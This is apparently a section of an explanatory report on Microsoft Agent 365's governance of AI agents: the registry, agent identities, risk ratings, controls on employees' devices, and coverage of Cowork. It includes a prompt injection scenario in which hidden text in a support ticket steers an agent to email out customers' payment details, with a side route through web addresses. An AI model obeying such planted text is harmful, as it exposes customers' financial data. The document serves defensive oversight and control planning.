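Suppose the broadband provider's developers have also built an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI software, to predict network faults. To register it, an administrator connects Agent 365 to the company's Bedrock account, grants access on both sides and tests the connection. Agent 365 then copies the details of the agents it finds there into the registry. The developers don't have to change the agent's code.

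When Agent 365 became generally available in May, its registry could list agents from Amazon and Google in preview. By June, Microsoft had added Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. Scheduled updates were still to come, so administrators had to update the registry manually, and a new agent would not appear until they did.

At Ignite in November, Microsoft announced that connected agents would also receive an Entra Agent ID automatically. The preview covers platforms from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December. The Anthropic product on the list is Claude Managed Agents, not Claude Cowork.

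Microsoft also added a setup guide and a way to connect some platforms using short-lived proof of identity from Entra instead of a stored password or key. A stored key, if stolen, could expose details of every agent on the platform.

Microsoft's controls reach further on some connected platforms than on others. On some, Agent 365 can show what users asked an agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded, while on others it may show little more than the agent's name and owner. In May, the only action administrators could take from the registry on a connected agent was to delete it, if the platform allowed that. Microsoft planned to let them start and stop agents as well.

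An Entra Agent ID also gives limited control over an agent that works mainly outside Microsoft's systems. The fault-prediction agent may read its data from a database on Amazon, using permissions that Amazon checks. Conditional Access doesn't check that request, so disabling the Agent ID probably wouldn't stop it. The provider would have to remove the agent's permissions in Amazon or stop the agent there.

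The Agent ID becomes more useful if the agent needs Microsoft 365 data, such as the engineers' calendars. For Bedrock, Microsoft recommends that the developers run a small helper program, called a sidecar, beside the agent. When the agent requests a token, the sidecar gets one from Entra, and the agent presents it to Microsoft Graph. An administrator can cut off that access in Entra without changing anything on Amazon's side. Setting this up takes development work, unlike adding the agent to the registry.

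At general availability, Agent 365 could manage ready-made agents from some suppliers, including Zendesk, Egnyte and Genspark, without any integration by the customer. Microsoft's partner list separates agents that are "registered" from those that are also "observable". A buyer should check for both, because an agent that is only registered appears in Agent 365, but the buyer may not be able to see what it does.

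The registry can't list an agent on a platform that nobody has connected. Separate software is needed to detect agents that employees install on their own computers. Lamanna's promise to track every agent therefore depends on the company first finding out which platforms its staff use.

### Finished features and previews

Microsoft often announces finished and unfinished features together. The table shows their latest known status in December 2026.

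| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent registry, approval of new agents, blocking and deletion | Generally available since May |
| Access packages and sponsors for agents | Generally available since May |
| Conditional Access for agents with delegated access | Generally available since May |
| Conditional Access for agents with their own access | Preview in May, with no later change of status announced |
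| Agents with their own user accounts in Copilot Studio | Preview since October |
| Connections to other suppliers' platforms, with Agent IDs | Preview |
| Lifecycle and inactivity policies | Preview |
| Managing agents across several tenants | Preview since August |
| Temporary privileges for agents, which end after a task | Preview since November |

Conditional Access for agents with their own access may still be in preview. Pozin and Baroudi wrote on 1 May that it was, while Microsoft that day listed Agent 365's support for agents "operating behind the scenes", such as the support-ticket agent, as generally available. These statements can both be true, because the listing covers Agent 365 as a whole and Conditional Access for these agents is one feature. Microsoft now requires a paid licence for that feature, but this doesn't show that the preview has ended. A company that plans to rely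 on it to contain agents running overnight should ask Microsoft whether its support commitments cover the feature yet.

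## Agent 365: detecting and blocking risky agents, and its coverage of Cowork

To detect that an attacker has taken control of an agent, Agent 365 depends on activity records and on security products that many Microsoft customers already own. A registry entry can name the person responsible for the agent, but it doesn't show whether this has happened. *Agent 365* (Miller, 2025), an analyst report updated in June 2026, describes the product as "not a service but a set of features" from Entra, Purview, Defender and other parts of Microsoft 365.

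### From a suspicious ticket to a restricted agent

According to Microsoft, Defender assesses whether someone has compromised the agent, Entra assesses risks to its identity, such as unusual sign-ins, and Purview assesses insider risk, such as careless handling of sensitive data.

Suppose the broadband provider's support-ticket agent can also open billing files, because some tickets are about bills. An attacker submits a ticket with hidden text telling the agent to collect customers' payment details and email them to an outside address. The agent starts opening hundreds of billing files. Defender might flag the hidden text, Entra the unusual access pattern, and Purview the number of Confidential files opened. A billing error affecting hundreds of customers could explain the last two signals, but all three together are much stronger evidence of an attack.

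According to AdminDroid, Conditional Access could already block an agent that Entra rated high-risk. But blocking the ticket agent would also stop it from assigning genuine faults.

On 19 October, Microsoft announced a more gradual response in Abdo (2026), *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Its **dynamic agent risk** feature combines signals about an agent's identity, data, device, cloud services, network traffic and behaviour while running. The risk rises as the agent drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists the responses that Conditional Access can then apply:

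- remove the agent's ability to change data, but let it keep reading
- narrow the data, resources and network paths it can use
- end its temporary access early
- require a person to approve higher-impact actions

The ticket agent might lose write access at a moderate rating. It could still read new tickets but not assign them, and it presumably couldn't email the payment details. It might still leak those details by opening a web address that contains them, since software may treat that as reading, so the provider would want to restrict the agent's network access at the same time. If the agent kept opening billing files, a higher rating could trigger the last resort, which is to shut it down, and alert the security team.

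The difficult part is judging what the organisation intended. If the provider changed its prices and received 900 billing questions in a day, the agent's behaviour would look much like the attack. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2026), in *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class*, asked how quickly companies would move from observing agents to blocking them, given the possible disruption to business. A sensible start is to let the software remove write access automatically and have a person decide whether to shut the agent down.

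Microsoft moved dynamic agent risk to preview on 17 November. Staff can see the same risk assessment in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Defender, Entra and Purview, so the security team and the IT department don't have to compare separate ratings.

Microsoft has also announced "Guardian Agents", which investigate changes in risk and contain other agents. They belong to Project Perception, its agent-based security system. A Guardian Agent investigating the ticket agent would presumably read the attacker's ticket too, so it would need its own protection against prompt injection.

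### Agents on employees' computers

An employee can install an agent on a laptop without telling anyone. In May, Microsoft began showing early-access customers which Windows devices were running OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and let them use Intune, Microsoft's device management product, to block common ways of starting it. By October, Microsoft could detect 60 types of agent on Windows, up from 25, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Detection on Macs was in preview.

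The danger a local agent poses depends on what it can reach. Microsoft planned for Defender to show each agent's device, its MCP servers, the identities it uses and the cloud resources those identities can access. If two engineers both run Claude Code, the security team could see that one uses it with a test folder and the other with the customer database.

A local agent often works through the employee's own account, so blocking that account would also stop the employee. Microsoft promised in November that security teams could restrict a risky local agent without affecting the employee's access.

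Discovery still has gaps. A list of 60 agents can't include a script an engineer wrote last week, and Defender can't inspect a personal laptop the company doesn't manage.

### Network controls and blocking during execution

Agent 365 can also use Entra to filter an agent's internet traffic. A company can limit connections to approved websites, filter risky file transfers and block some prompt injection attacks. These controls cover agents on users' devices and those built in Copilot Studio. They would help if the ticket agent tried to send payment details to an unknown website, but not if the attacker used a site that the provider had approved.

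Defender can act while an agent is working. Microsoft designed it to block a coding agent on a user's device if the agent shows malicious behaviour, such as trying to steal sensitive data, and to raise an alert. Other agents get this protection only when they call their tools through the Agent 365 tools gateway, not directly.

| Feature | Agents covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic agent risk | Described for agents in general | Preview since November |
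| Graduated Conditional Access responses | Described for agents in general | Private preview in October |
| Defender's detection of weaknesses and attacks | Foundry and Copilot Studio agents | Preview in May |
| Blocking through the tools gateway | Agents that use the gateway | Preview in May |
| Discovery on employees' computers | 60 types on Windows; Macs in preview in October | Generally available in November |
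| Blocking on employees' computers | Coding agents | Preview planned for June |
| Network controls | Copilot Studio agents and agents on users' devices | Generally available since May |

### How much applies to Cowork

Microsoft lists Agent 365's support for agents that act on behalf of users as generally available, and Cowork is such an agent. But that doesn't establish which Agent 365 features work with Cowork. Microsoft's June guide for Cowork administrators covers plugins, models, browser use, billing and Purview, and links to general pages on managing agents. It doesn't mention Agent 365, an Entra Agent ID or a risk level.

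Cowork appeared in the agent registry during the preview. A troubleshooting answer on Microsoft's documentation site directed administrators to "All agents" to check its availability setting, and *Control 4.15*, a third-party governance guide, gave the same location.

The position since general release is less clear. On 17 June, the day after the release, a customer reported in TimMcG (2026), *Cowork tab appearing despite Admin settings*, that Cowork had appeared for some users although the company hadn't set up billing for it. The customer tried to block Cowork but couldn't find it in the registry. Nobody replied to the post. This is a single report made very soon after a major release, so the missing entry may have been a temporary fault.

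More recent evidence suggests that Microsoft now treats Cowork separately from most agents. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* describes a November preview that sorts work into categories such as "project scheduling". For agents, including those from connected platforms, the results appear on the agent's Activity tab and in the registry's map. Cowork's results appear on its own page and under cost management, because Microsoft classes them as a person's work activity. Cowork could still have a registry entry, but Microsoft's Cowork guide doesn't make clear whether it does.

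Microsoft documents no Entra Agent ID for Cowork, which uses the employee's sign-in. By contrast, *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Copilot's new Autopilot feature can run recurring work under its own identity. If Cowork has no Agent ID, a rule that blocks all agent identities won't stop it.

Microsoft doesn't document a risk level for Cowork either, and Cowork isn't among the agents it named for Defender's protections. The closest substitute is Microsoft's Purview template for risky AI use, but its alerts may flag the employee when a malicious email is to blame. The company would then need a way to restrict Cowork without restricting the employee. Microsoft has promised this for local agents, but its Cowork guide describes nothing similar.

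**Blocking.** The registry has a block button, but an administrator can use it on Cowork only if Cowork has an entry there. The documented way to control access is through billing. This seems to have worked for TimMcG's company, where users could open the Cowork tab and type a request, but Copilot then failed to sign in. Microsoft doesn't explain in the guide whether withdrawing access also stops a task already running. In an emergency, the user should cancel the task. Disabling the user's account is stronger, but it also locks the user out, and Cowork might continue until its existing access tokens expire.

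A company doesn't need Agent 365 to use Cowork. Microsoft's June notice, as reproduced by PUPUWEB, doesn't list it among Cowork's requirements. But every Cowork user fits Microsoft's description of the people an Agent 365 licence covers. A company that wants Agent 365 to govern Cowork should ask Microsoft how many licences it needs and which features they would add.

The network controls probably don't cover Cowork's main work, because it runs in Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft didn't list Cowork among the supported agents. Browser tasks are a possible exception, since they run on the user's device. Agent 365 might identify that traffic as coming from an agent, or it might classify it only as an employee using Edge.

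A company that already has Agent 365 can answer some of these questions with a test account. An administrator can look for Cowork in the registry, run a task and check whether Entra's sign-in logs show an agent. The administrator can then apply a Conditional Access rule that blocks agents for the test account and see whether Cowork still opens a test file.

### The case for one management layer

On this evidence, a company that uses only Cowork has little reason to buy Agent 365, though one with agents from several suppliers has more. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin expect most large companies to end up with several suppliers. They argue that companies already using Entra, Intune and Defender can adopt Agent 365 more easily than a separate product. Their firm, Futurum, works with many technology companies and disclosed that it used AI to help produce the article.

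Vasu Jakkal, a senior Microsoft security executive, similarly argued in CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026) that companies should give agents the protection they already give people. The comparison is useful for an agent that signs in and opens files. But the ticket agent can read 900 tickets before an employee finishes one, so controls designed for people may react too slowly.

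Little has been published about customers' experience with Agent 365. Aaron Reich of Avanade, a consultancy that Microsoft co-founded, said that Agent 365 had given the firm "real visibility into agent activity" and reduced its risk. Yuji Shono of NTT DATA, an IT services company, said Agent 365 let the company "scale and govern AI agents with confidence". Microsoft published both statements in its own announcements, and neither included figures. A count of attacks stopped, or of harmless agents blocked by mistake, would be more useful to a buyer.

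### Objections and Microsoft's replies

Cost is the most immediate objection. At list prices, a company with 800 users would pay $79,200 a month for Microsoft 365 E7, compared with $12,000 for Agent 365 alone, although E7 includes several other products. Digital Matters reports that customers without E7 need Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, a device security product, as well as Agent 365 to use the new risk controls. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, recommends several further licences, including one for Entra ID Governance to handle sponsors who leave.

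Microsoft responds that charging per person keeps costs predictable as the number of agents grows. It also includes the registry's basic inventory in Microsoft 365 Business plans, and in November it opened usage reports for agents on its own platforms to customers who have qualifying subscriptions but no Agent 365 licence, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026). Small organisations can therefore see many of their agents, but they still have to pay for the controls that automatically restrict a risky one.

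A second concern is dependence on Microsoft. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin compare Agent 365 to Microsoft's sign-in system, which the company earlier made a business standard. Once a company has hundreds of access rules and years of agent records in one product, leaving becomes expensive. Microsoft replies that Agent 365 also manages agents from competitors such as Amazon and Google. At Ignite, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". This supports choosing an AI model and controls from different suppliers, but Microsoft supplies both Cowork and its controls.

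Hinchcliffe proposes a test of such dependence for Microsoft IQ, which gives agents business context. A customer should be able to move its policy decisions and records of past actions, among other things, to another system and keep operating. The same test would suit Agent 365. The broadband provider could export the ticket agent's rules and activity history, then see whether another product could use them.

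Microsoft still labels many of the features that would stop an attack automatically as previews, and it may change them before release. It has finished others, including the network controls and discovery on Windows. A company can reasonably try the risk ratings now, but it shouldn't yet rely on them to catch misuse when deciding whether to give an agent wider access.

The hardest objection to answer is that agents on some outside platforms report too little to Agent 365. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin warn that suppliers with competing management products may resist giving it the visibility it needs. Microsoft is widening the coverage. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that GitHub began sending its agents' activity to Agent 365 in November. But Microsoft owns GitHub, so this is weak evidence that competitors will cooperate.

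A dangerous agent could look safe in Agent 365 if records of its actions are missing. If a platform reports only an agent's name and owner, Agent 365 may have no evidence of risky behavior to assess. Before relying on a low risk rating, a company could have a test agent on each platform perform ten known actions, such as opening a labelled file or calling an outside tool, and count how many appear in Agent 365.
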